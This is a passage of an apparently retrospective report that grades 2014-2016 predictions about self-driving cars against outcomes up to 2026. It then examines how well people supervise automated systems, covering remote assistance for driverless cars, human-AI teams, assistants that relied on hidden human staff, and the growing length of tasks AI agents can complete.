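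This claim was about feasibility, so slow regulation does not excuse the missed date. No such car existed by the end of December 2017, so this report rates the claim "too early". Electrek (2015) reported that Musk, speaking at Stanford in October 2015, suggested measuring AI progress by whether one's predicted dates were getting closer or further away. His own were getting closer quickly, but the first of his three estimates turned out to be by far the most accurate.

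Two later promises were more specific. In January 2016 Musk tweeted that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York (reprinted in Fortune, 2016). In October 2016 Tesla planned a drive between the same cities by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" (IndustryWeek, *Tesla Hastens Self-Driving Future as New Models Add Hardware*, 2016). Tesla confirmed early in 2018 that the drive had not taken place, according to The Drive. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the country without taking over once, but he sat at the wheel and watched the whole way. Neither promise was met on time, and an empty car still cannot make the trip on request.

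Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, was more careful. In his March 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that he and his team were "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was partly a statement of purpose, since he had just called the timing hard to predict, but it clearly implied a date of autumn 2019. At that point, even Waymo's public customers in Arizona usually had a safety driver. The claim is rated "too early", by about a year for a teenager in a Phoenix suburb that Waymo served and by nearly five years for one in San Francisco, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in June 2024.

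Urmson also argued that improving driver assistance step by step would never produce a self-driving car, any more than practice at jumping would teach him to fly. That claim has held up less well, because Tesla took this incremental approach and began offering driverless rides to the public, though more than five years after Waymo.

One company's forecast was right. In 2015, Google hoped to have its technology on the market by 2020, according to the same Korosec article that reported Musk's two-year prediction. Waymo was charging for rides in 2018 and offered them without safety drivers in 2020. Few people repeat Google's forecast, perhaps because it was modest and came true.

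Ford made the most precise promise. It said that by 2021 it would have a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal in commercial operation as a taxi, driving itself within mapped boundaries at Level 4 on SAE's scale. It also planned to build the cars in high volume, though it gave no number (Fortune (2016)). In 2020 it postponed the launch to 2022, and then it closed Argo. Other companies have since built the kind of car Ford described. Amazon's Zoox began giving free public rides in one in Las Vegas in September 2025, and Tesla's Cybercabs followed a year later. Ford had specified the place and conditions and left out everything that later made Level 5 look so distant, but its date was still too early.

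John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, made the boldest claims. In September 2016 he wrote that "within five years a fully autonomous fleet of cars" would provide most Lyft rides across the country (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*). He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025 (Los Angeles Times, *Lyft president predicts a driverless future, says Tesla has it all wrong*, 2016). In 2021 human drivers were still providing almost all of Lyft's rides. In March 2025 the company was preparing to add partners' driverless cars that summer, according to an executive in *Lyft's autonomous revolution* (Bird, 2025). Figures from David Risher, Lyft's current head, give a rough measure of the ownership claim. He put the number of rides a year at 160 billion in private cars and perhaps 3 billion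 with Lyft and its competitor, which gives private cars about 98% of the total (Masters of Scale, *Lyft’s bold plan to overtake Uber in the race for rideshare’s future*). These figures are not limited to major cities, but the claim missed by too much for that to make much difference.

### What analysts and the press forecast

Business Insider's research arm predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. It counted any car that could steer, brake and accelerate "with limited or no driver interaction", according to a repost by Georgetown Watch, *10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020* (2016). Tesla's Autopilot already met that definition in 2015, and by 2020 many makers were selling cars that could hold a lane and keep their distance, so the forecast may well have come true on those terms. In the ordinary sense of "self-driving", it was far too early, since Waymo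 had only a few hundred cars in the Phoenix area that year. The same analysts expected fully autonomous cars, able to handle every situation on the road, to appear in 2019, but none did.

Juniper Research forecast almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles by 2025, with consumer adoption taking off in 2021, according to Automotive Fleet. Even at the end of 2026, Waymo and Tesla had little more than 5,000 driverless taxis between them. Chinese operators have thousands more, but Juniper's forecast was still more than a thousand times too high.

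IHS Automotive made a more restrained forecast. In 2014 it expected sales of nearly 230,000 self-driving cars in 2025 and 11.8 million in 2035, according to AI Online's *Self-Driving Cars Moving into the Industry’s Driver’s Seat*. The forecast was too early, and sales in 2025 were far below it even counting Level 3 cars, as IHS intended. Carmakers offered Level 3 on only a few expensive models, and the taxi companies were buying only thousands of cars.

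By 2016 IHS had raised its forecast for 2025 to 600,000 self-driving cars, which was less accurate than its earlier figure. Fortune (2016) reported the new forecast for 2035 as nearly 21 million cars on the world's roads, but the number seems to refer to a single year's sales. Autocar Professional gives the growth rate as 43% a year from 2025, and at that rate 600,000 would grow to about 21 million in ten years. If the figure is for annual sales, a reader who relied on Fortune would be judging a much smaller forecast than the one IHS made.

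IHS also expected cars with no driver controls at all around 2030. Tesla was running them as taxis in 2026, so this forecast was somewhat too late. IHS had expected ordinary buyers to adopt self-driving first, in cars that still had steering wheels. Instead, taxi companies put driverless cars into service while private owners still had to watch the road.

### How the cautious voices did

Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who had worked on automated driving for decades, published the best-known sceptical article of the period, *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, in Scientific American in June 2016. He joked that electronic chauffeurs would soon take people anywhere, as long as the trip had no left turns across traffic, no snow, no traffic police and no streets where pedestrians might step out. He predicted that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until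 2075, though he said they might come a little sooner. The South China Morning Post also reported the 2075 date.

The 2075 forecast could still prove right, since no such car exists. But Shladover was too pessimistic about everyday city driving. Four years after his article, the public could ride in cars without a driver through suburbs with many left turns and pedestrians, and by 2024 they could do so throughout San Francisco. The objection about snow has held up better. Denver, the only Waymo city with regular heavy snow, was among the last to open.

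In *The Truth about “Self-Driving” Cars*, Shladover (2016) expected the next decade to bring systems limited to specific conditions, and Waymo's taxis fit that description very well. However, the examples he called feasible and perhaps inevitable were automatic parking valets, slow campus shuttles, convoys of closely spaced trucks, and freeway driving in dedicated lanes. Ten years later, truck convoys have not become a regular business and nobody has built the dedicated lanes, so even Shladover, the leading sceptic, was too early on those two. He also expected automation to start where roads were simplest. It did start in easy suburbs, but then expanded into dense cities, where the taxi customers were.

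Todd Litman, who runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, wrote for transport planners and updated his forecasts regularly. In the mid-2010s, he expected some benefits, such as independent travel for well-off people who could not drive, to begin in the 2020s or 2030s. He expected most other benefits, including less congestion and cheaper travel for people on low incomes, in the 2040s to 2060s. Blind and elderly people were using Waymo's taxis in the 2020s, so the first part was right, although a twenty-year window made it easier to get right. It is too early to judge the second part. A press summary, Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015), gave only the last date in his range, which made Litman sound far more pessimistic than he was.

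Litman later became more pessimistic. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (2020) moved the first benefits to the 2030s or 2040s and most of the rest to the 2050s and 2060s. Waymo opened to the public in Arizona a few months later, so the new date for the first benefits soon proved too late. The current edition has returned it to the 2030s. Musk, IHS and Litman had all revised their forecasts in line with the industry's mood at the time, Musk and IHS towards optimism and Litman towards pessimism, and all three would have been more accurate if they had kept their earlier dates.

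*Car and Driver*'s *How We See It* (2016) made the strongest prediction: "The fully automated car will never happen." It argued that such cars would need a closed network of vehicles in constant communication, which would be impossible on streets with cyclists and dogs. If "fully automated" means Level 5, the prediction is still open. But the argument has already failed, because Waymo's cars share streets with cyclists and dogs every day without needing information from other people's cars.

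Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University, told a Senate committee in March 2016 that self-driving cars were not ready for widespread use, and certainly not without a person in the driver's seat. She cited bad weather, how easily the cars' sensors could be fooled, and how little the companies had done to prove that the cars were safe. Her claim was less risky than a forecast for 2021 because it described the present, but it was still worth making when company heads were promising full autonomy within two years. She was right, and the first public service without safety drivers did not open for more than four years.

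The 2016 Stanford panel's forecast was much closer to the companies' forecasts than to Cummings's. In the transport chapter of its report for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the panel expected self-driving to become commonplace soon and city residents to own fewer cars as a result. "Soon" is too vague to judge on its own. If it means by 2030, the year the panel was writing about, the claim could still prove true, but only if self-driving increases enormously in the next four years. The panel's only near-term date came from an outside report, whose prediction of wide adoption by 2020 it repeated without objection. That date, which matches the one in Business Insider's headline, was too early.

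Cautious forecasters were wrong less often, partly because they chose distant dates or described the present. When their dates were too late, they had mostly underestimated what a car could do within a limited area.

### How late the promises were

The timing ratio of a promise depends on which event counts as fulfilling it, so the table uses two for Urmson.

| Promise | Event | Years given | Years taken | Timing ratio |
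|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | Tesla's first public rides without a monitor, January 2026 | 2 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | Waymo open to the public near Phoenix, October 2020 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Urmson, March 2015 | Waymo open to everyone in San Francisco, June 2024 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Ford's own driverless taxi, not here by December 2026 | 5.4 | at least 10.3 | at least 1.9 |

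The table compares Musk's promise with the launch of Tesla's taxis in one city, which favors him because he had promised a car that could handle any road. By that standard, the ratio is at least 5.5 and still growing. His 2014 estimate of five or six years gives a ratio of about 2 for the one-city launch, close to Ford's minimum and to Urmson's figure for San Francisco. Three or four promises are too few to support a rule, but a reader in 2016 who doubled the more cautious company forecasts would have come fairly close.

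### Why the dates slipped

The forecasters knew about rare situations. Urmson showed his audience a woman in an electric wheelchair whom his car had encountered in California as she chased a duck in circles on the road. Musk dismissed a rival's home-made system because its 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases", in the same interview in which he promised complete autonomy in two years. He thought Tesla already had all the pieces and only had to refine them, but refining them was most of the work. Urmson estimated that human drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once in 100,000 miles, and that a self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions a mile. To match people, the car has to make about 100 million decisions between such mistakes, so a week of good driving is very little evidence that it can.

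Proving safety is a separate problem from achieving it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far cars would have to drive to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. If r is the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the cars beat the human rate, that chance has to be no more than 5% for a car that is merely as safe as a person:

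(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 is just short of it, but a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. No company could have produced this evidence by 2017 or 2021.

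Waymo opened its service relying on simulation, tests with safety drivers and counts of less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported 201 collisions in California, or 6.0 per million miles, according to Hubbard. California counts any contact, however minor, so this rate cannot be compared directly with the human crash rate in Urmson's talk.

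Cost did more to drive companies out than any single technical failure. When Ford closed Argo, its chief executive, Jim Farley, wrote that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. A cheap car solves only part of the cost problem. Charging, insurance, maintenance, parking, data, and ground and remote staff also make up a large share of the cost, the finance chief of Pony.ai, a Chinese driverless-taxi company, told the newspaper that published 刘's report. A taxi that drives nearly half its miles empty has to cover all these costs with fares from the remaining miles.

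Regulation explains less of the delay than the companies suggested. Musk expected officials to delay a technology that was already finished, but Arizona let Waymo run cars with nobody at the wheel in 2017, the year by which Tesla was supposed to be ready. Tesla didn't follow because its software wasn't good enough. Rules have mattered more since then. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, and Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida, where operators face fewer restrictions.

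Probably the largest mistake was expecting success in one place to spread quickly. Zimmer, Juniper and Business Insider all wrote as if millions of cars would soon follow the first working one. Waymo took about six years to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to 14 cities, each of which needed its own mapping, testing and local preparation. Musk had promised to avoid this with "a general solution that works anywhere", but Reuters reported that in July 2026 he and his executives were explaining to analysts how conditions differ from city to city. Tesla's rapid growth that autumn may yet show that its approach spreads faster.

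### The marks

| Claim | Source | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete autonomy, safer than a person | Musk, 2015 | December 2017 | Tesla's first public rides without a monitor came in January 2026, in one city | Too early |
| An empty Tesla can come from New York to Los Angeles | Musk, 2016 | January 2018 | Not possible yet | Too early |
| Tesla drives coast to coast without a touch | Musk, 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive | Too early |
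| Google's technology on the market | Google, 2015 | 2020 | Public driverless rides from October 2020 | Right |
| His son will need no licence | Urmson, 2015 | Autumn 2019 | Public service near Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2024 | Too early |
| Taxi with no wheel or pedals in commercial operation | Ford, 2016 | 2021 | Ford closed Argo in 2022 | Too early |
| Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | Zimmer, 2016 | September 2021 | Almost none by then | Too early |
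| Private car ownership all but ends in big US cities | Zimmer, 2016 | 2025 | Private cars still dominate | Too early |
| 10 million self-driving cars | Business Insider | 2020 | A few hundred driverless cars near Phoenix | Too early, unless driver assistance counts |
| Almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles | Juniper | 2025 | Thousands | Too early |
| 230,000 self-driving cars sold in a year | IHS, 2014 | 2025 | Far fewer | Too early |
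| Cars with no driver controls | IHS, 2014 | Around 2030 | In service as taxis in 2026 | Too late for taxis, open for private cars |
| No car that drives in every situation | Shladover, 2016 | Until 2075 | None exists | Open |
| Truck convoys and automated freeway lanes | Shladover, 2016 | 2026 | Neither is in regular use | Too early |
| First benefits for people who cannot drive | Litman, mid-2010s | 2020s or 2030s | Driverless taxis carry them now | Right |
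| Most other benefits | Litman, mid-2010s | 2040s to 2060s | Not yet | Open |
| The fully automated car will never happen | Car and Driver, 2016 | None | No Level 5 car exists, but the argument has failed | Open |
| Not ready to do without a person at the wheel | Cummings, 2016 | At the time | First public service came in 2020 | Right |
| Wide adoption | Stanford panel, 2016, citing another report | 2020 | One small service | Too early |
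| Self-driving soon commonplace | Stanford panel, 2016 | None given | About one American mile in 16,000 is Waymo's | Unmarkable, or open if it means 2030 |

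## How much human supervision AI systems still need

Most of the missed dates for self-driving cars were for taking the person out of the driver's seat. Between 2014 and 2016 people also made broader claims about human supervision, and these differed. Google argued that people could not safely supervise a nearly autonomous car, so the car had to do all the driving. Others held that a person and a machine together would outperform either one alone, which suggested that people would stay involved. Software companies offered assistants that seemed to work without human help, and thousands of researchers warned that weapons would soon choose their own targets.

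### Why people supervise machines badly

Google's argument rested on a problem that industrial psychologists had described decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls did most of the work, but a human operator still had to monitor the controls and take over when they failed. She argued that automation made people worse at both jobs.

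Human monitoring fails because people's attention lapses. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changed. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

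Taking over is even harder. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may now be inexperienced at running it by hand. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. In manually run plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that time, and usually has to act because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

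Her simplest remedy was for the system to shut itself down, without involving a person, where stopping is easy and does little harm. This doesn't work for an aircraft in flight. A car is an intermediate case, since it can usually pull over but may cause a crash if it stops in a fast lane.

Google found that some people stopped paying attention when its cars drove themselves. In autumn 2012, it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers had promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew that a camera was filming them. One still turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for his laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. Waymo's chief executive later said that test users had also napped and put on makeup at up to 56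 miles an hour, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after users napped behind the wheel* (2017).

Google considered features to keep drivers alert, but research on takeover times discouraged it. In a Virginia Tech study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in a government study some took up to 17 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds. Google decided to build a car that would never need its passenger to drive, also because it wanted to serve people who cannot drive at all.

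This was a small test of one company's staff, and Google didn't say how many had misbehaved. Crash investigations provide a much larger test, although the earliest offered Google little support. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its inquiry after identifying no trend that pointed to a safety defect, but said this did not rule one out.

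A longer investigation, described in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), reached a different conclusion. It covered 956 crashes between 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those 211 crashes.

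For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of what the driver did, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention test at the time.

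The other 50 of the 109 crashes illustrate Bainbridge's point about takeover. The hazard was visible for less than five seconds, less time than the Virginia Tech drivers needed to regain control. Someone already driving might have avoided the crash or made it less severe, but someone only supervising probably could not have. The comparison is rough because the takeover times come from different cars and conditions.

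A collection of crashes leaves out every time an alert driver stepped in and nothing happened, so it cannot show how often supervision fails, or whether people using Autopilot crash more often than people driving by hand. The car's design explains some of the inattention. When a driver tried to correct the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while rival systems allowed the correction and then resumed. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between weak checks on the driver's attention and a system that drivers could use almost anywhere, and it linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot to strengthen those checks.

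In early 2024, two cars using Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary vehicles on freeways, killing three people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and that Ford's monitoring could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight (NTSB, 2026). It also found that the driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk and going about 27 miles an hour over the limit, so that crash is poor evidence about ordinary drivers.

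Google was right that people are poor supervisors of nearly autonomous cars. The evidence is strongest for Level 2, where the person has to watch all the time. It is weaker for Level 3, where the car asks the person to take over, because carmakers have sold so few Level 3 cars. Tesla also reached driverless taxis by a different route from Google's, though after many crashes that an alert driver could have avoided.

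### Remote help for cars with nobody in them

Google responded to the handover problem by removing the human driver. *Green lights for our self-driving vehicle prototypes* (Urmson, May 2015) described the goal as a car that could "shoulder the entire burden of driving". The company's explanation that October went further, promising journeys with "no human intervention". Waymo's cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but people still help the cars remotely.

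Help usually begins with a request from the car. When the car meets something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure, its software sends a question to an operations centre. An agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path round the obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against its sensor data and can reject it. The software controls the car throughout. The agent then returns to a shared pool to take questions from other cars.

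Waymo published a staffing figure for the first time in February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 cars / 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

Agents do not monitor cars between questions. There were about 43 cars for each agent, but many of the 3,000 cars are parked, charging or being cleaned at any given time. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a moving car averages 20 miles an hour, which is a guess, about 1,200 cars were moving at once, or 17 for each agent. Some of the 70 agents belonged to a specialist team that deals with crashes, police and towing.

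A comparison with taxi drivers is more informative. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in that time Waymo gave about 400,000 rides. That is around 34 rides per agent hour, far more than a taxi driver can manage. The figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. It also reflects only one point in time. Waymo had 4,488 cars by late November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. With the same 70 agents, the ratio would have risen to 64 cars per agent, but Waymo expected its staffing to change.

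To judge how much the cars depend on people, one would need to know how often an agent's answer changes what a car does, and none of these figures shows that. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies that question in February 2026 (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox). According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for the delay on the link between car and agent.

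The companies gave their reasons in letters, which the senator's office published in a single file with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo withheld both the frequency and its official ratio of agents to vehicles as trade secrets. It also argued that a raw count of requests would mislead, because the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo could instead count only the answers that a car received and acted on. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6% now, but it gave no total. Its figures therefore show that the cars got better at one kind of problem, but not that they need less help.

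Tesla gives its staff more direct control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can take over a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company said in its letter that nobody had used it outside training. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence rather than an American one.

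All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's staff cited a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information. The case shows that an agent's advice can decide what a car does, though one case can't show how often this happens. Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey announced a bill that would set standards for remote staff and require companies to report on them.

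A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many Waymo cars needing human help at once. About a third of the city lost electricity, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. At a later hearing reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials said Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked fire crews on the way to two fires.

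The backlog formed because a small staff is enough only as long as the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 8,400 an hour, or about seven for each moving car. That is more than enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars send the same question within minutes. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer questions.

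Google's claim has partly held up. Its cars no longer need a driver, which was the central point, and Google achieved this in 2020, its target year. But if "no human intervention" also rules out remote advice from people, the claim was too early.

### Teams of people and machines

The period's most popular argument for keeping people involved came from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which a player could consult a computer. These pairs became known as "centaurs". In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov attributed their win to the way they had worked with their machines.

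In *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* (2014), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, used chess to argue for pairing people with AI. He wrote that the best chess player alive was a centaur, a team of humans and chess programs, and cited a 2014 tournament in which centaurs won 53 games and computers alone won 42. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kelly did not say how many games each group played. Two years later, a National Science and Technology Council report also claimed that a weaker chess computer could often beat a stronger one if it had a human teammate, and that in many applications a team could do better than a person or a machine alone.

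Chess soon stopped supporting the argument. A program playing alone, entered as Zor, won a mixed tournament in 2017. In December of that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. Today's best programs have ratings roughly 700 points above the best human players. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker side's expected share of the points is:

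1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

So a person would expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games. The rating gap is approximate because computers and people are rated in separate pools, but a human partner this much weaker will rarely spot a real mistake. In top correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly every game now ends in a draw. People can still choose which lines the computer examines, but it has become very hard to show that this wins games.

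The council's other example, from medicine, was a set of error rates for finding breast cancer in images of lymph nodes: 7.5% for the software, 3.5% for a pathologist and 0.5% for the two combined. The figures came from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), in which Dayong Wang and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random slide with cancer above a random slide without it. The scores were 0.925, 0.966 and 0.995. Subtracting each from 1 gives the council's "error rates", to within a tenth of a percentage point, so they are not shares of wrong diagnoses. The advantage of combining software and pathologist did not last long either. By the end of 2017, Babak Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues had reported in *JAMA* that the best program in the contest Wang's group had entered scored 0.994 without a pathologist's help.

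Two examples cannot settle a general claim. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT tested it in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They registered their plan in advance and looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured three things on the same task: people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments with 370 separate results. For each result they compared the team with whichever partner did better alone:

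g = (team's average − better partner's average) / standard deviation

The effect size g is the difference between the team's score and the better partner's, divided by the standard deviation so that very different tasks can be compared on one scale. A positive g means the team beat both the person and the AI working alone. The pooled g was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so on average the teams did somewhat worse than the better partner. They did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 for that comparison. A hospital that gives its doctors AI advice may well see them improve but still do worse than the AI would have done alone.

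Within that average, adding the AI helped where people were better on their own (g = 0.46), but adding a person hurt where the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The MIT researchers suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, the usual human-AI team loses its value as AI improves.

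The finding may not apply to all work that people do with AI. In most of the experiments, the AI offered an answer and a person made the final decision, which is only one way to divide the work. Most also concerned decisions, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image. Teams did better on creative tasks, but it is still uncertain whether they outperformed the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The AI systems in the experiments are also several generations old.

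Newer work with language models has mostly fitted the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76%, and the doctors with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used GPT-4 had received no training in it, and many seem to have gained little from its better answers.

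A Swedish trial of breast screening got better results by changing how the work was organized. Normally two radiologists read every scan. Under the new method, software first rated each scan for risk, and only those with a high rating went to two radiologists instead of one. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the results for nearly 106,000 women in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The new method detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal method, and reduced the reading work by 44%. No group had the software alone, so the trial does not show that the radiologists added anything to it. But it supports Kasparov's view that how people and machines work together matters as much as how capable each is.

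Kelly's claim about chess may have been right when he made it, but it was wrong within about three years. The council's wider claim can't be judged right or wrong, because "many applications" is not a specific number and one good example in each of several fields would satisfy it. If the claim meant that human-AI teams usually do better than either the human or the AI alone, it was wrong.

### Assistants with hidden staff, and agents with few

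Facebook's M and Amy, a scheduling assistant from x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI), were among several digital assistants that depended on workers whom users never saw. When a user copied Amy into an email, the software appeared to arrange the meeting by itself. Ellen Huet's Bloomberg article *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots* (2016) described x.ai employees who spent up to 12 hours a day checking how the software had interpreted people's messages. Both companies planned to need fewer workers as the software learned from the workers' corrections.

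M never reached the point of working without staff. Facebook closed it in January 2018, and according to a source who spoke to *Wired*, software had never handled more than about 30% of its work. The requests varied too much, and each success encouraged users to ask for something harder. x.ai, which did the narrower job of scheduling, kept going until another company bought it in 2021 and closed the service. Neither company gave a firm date for doing without staff, but if M's supporters meant by 2020 when they said "soon", they expected it too early.

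Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, forecast in October 2015 that by 2020 "autonomous software agents outside of human control" would take part in 5% of all economic transactions. Gartner meant agents that would hold money of their own, and it excluded programs that people closely controlled. Under a looser definition, the forecast would already have been true in 2015, when software that checks card payments for fraud took part in a large share of transactions. By the end of 2020, the agents Gartner meant took part in far less than 5% of the world's transactions. AI agents can now shop and pay for people, but normally within limits that a person has set, so the forecast still has not come true. Its timing ratio is at least 2.1.

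What changed after 2020 was the length of task that software could finish by itself. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures this with the time horizon. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs:

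chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. By early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

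A model with a time horizon of ten hours fails half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, so the figure doesn't show that a person can safely leave it unsupervised for that long. For an 80% chance of success, the task has to be about one-fifth as long. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and much real work has neither.

Suppose a task would take an engineer ten hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes one hour. If the engineer checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, the task takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours, four fewer than without the agent. If the engineer skips the check, half the finished work is wrong.

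Engineers at AI companies increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

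In 2015, M's staff did the parts of each job that the software could not do, while today's engineers decide what the software should do and whether the result is good enough. This change brings back Bainbridge's problem, because engineers who write little code get less practice at it, and agents produce work faster than anyone can read it closely.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

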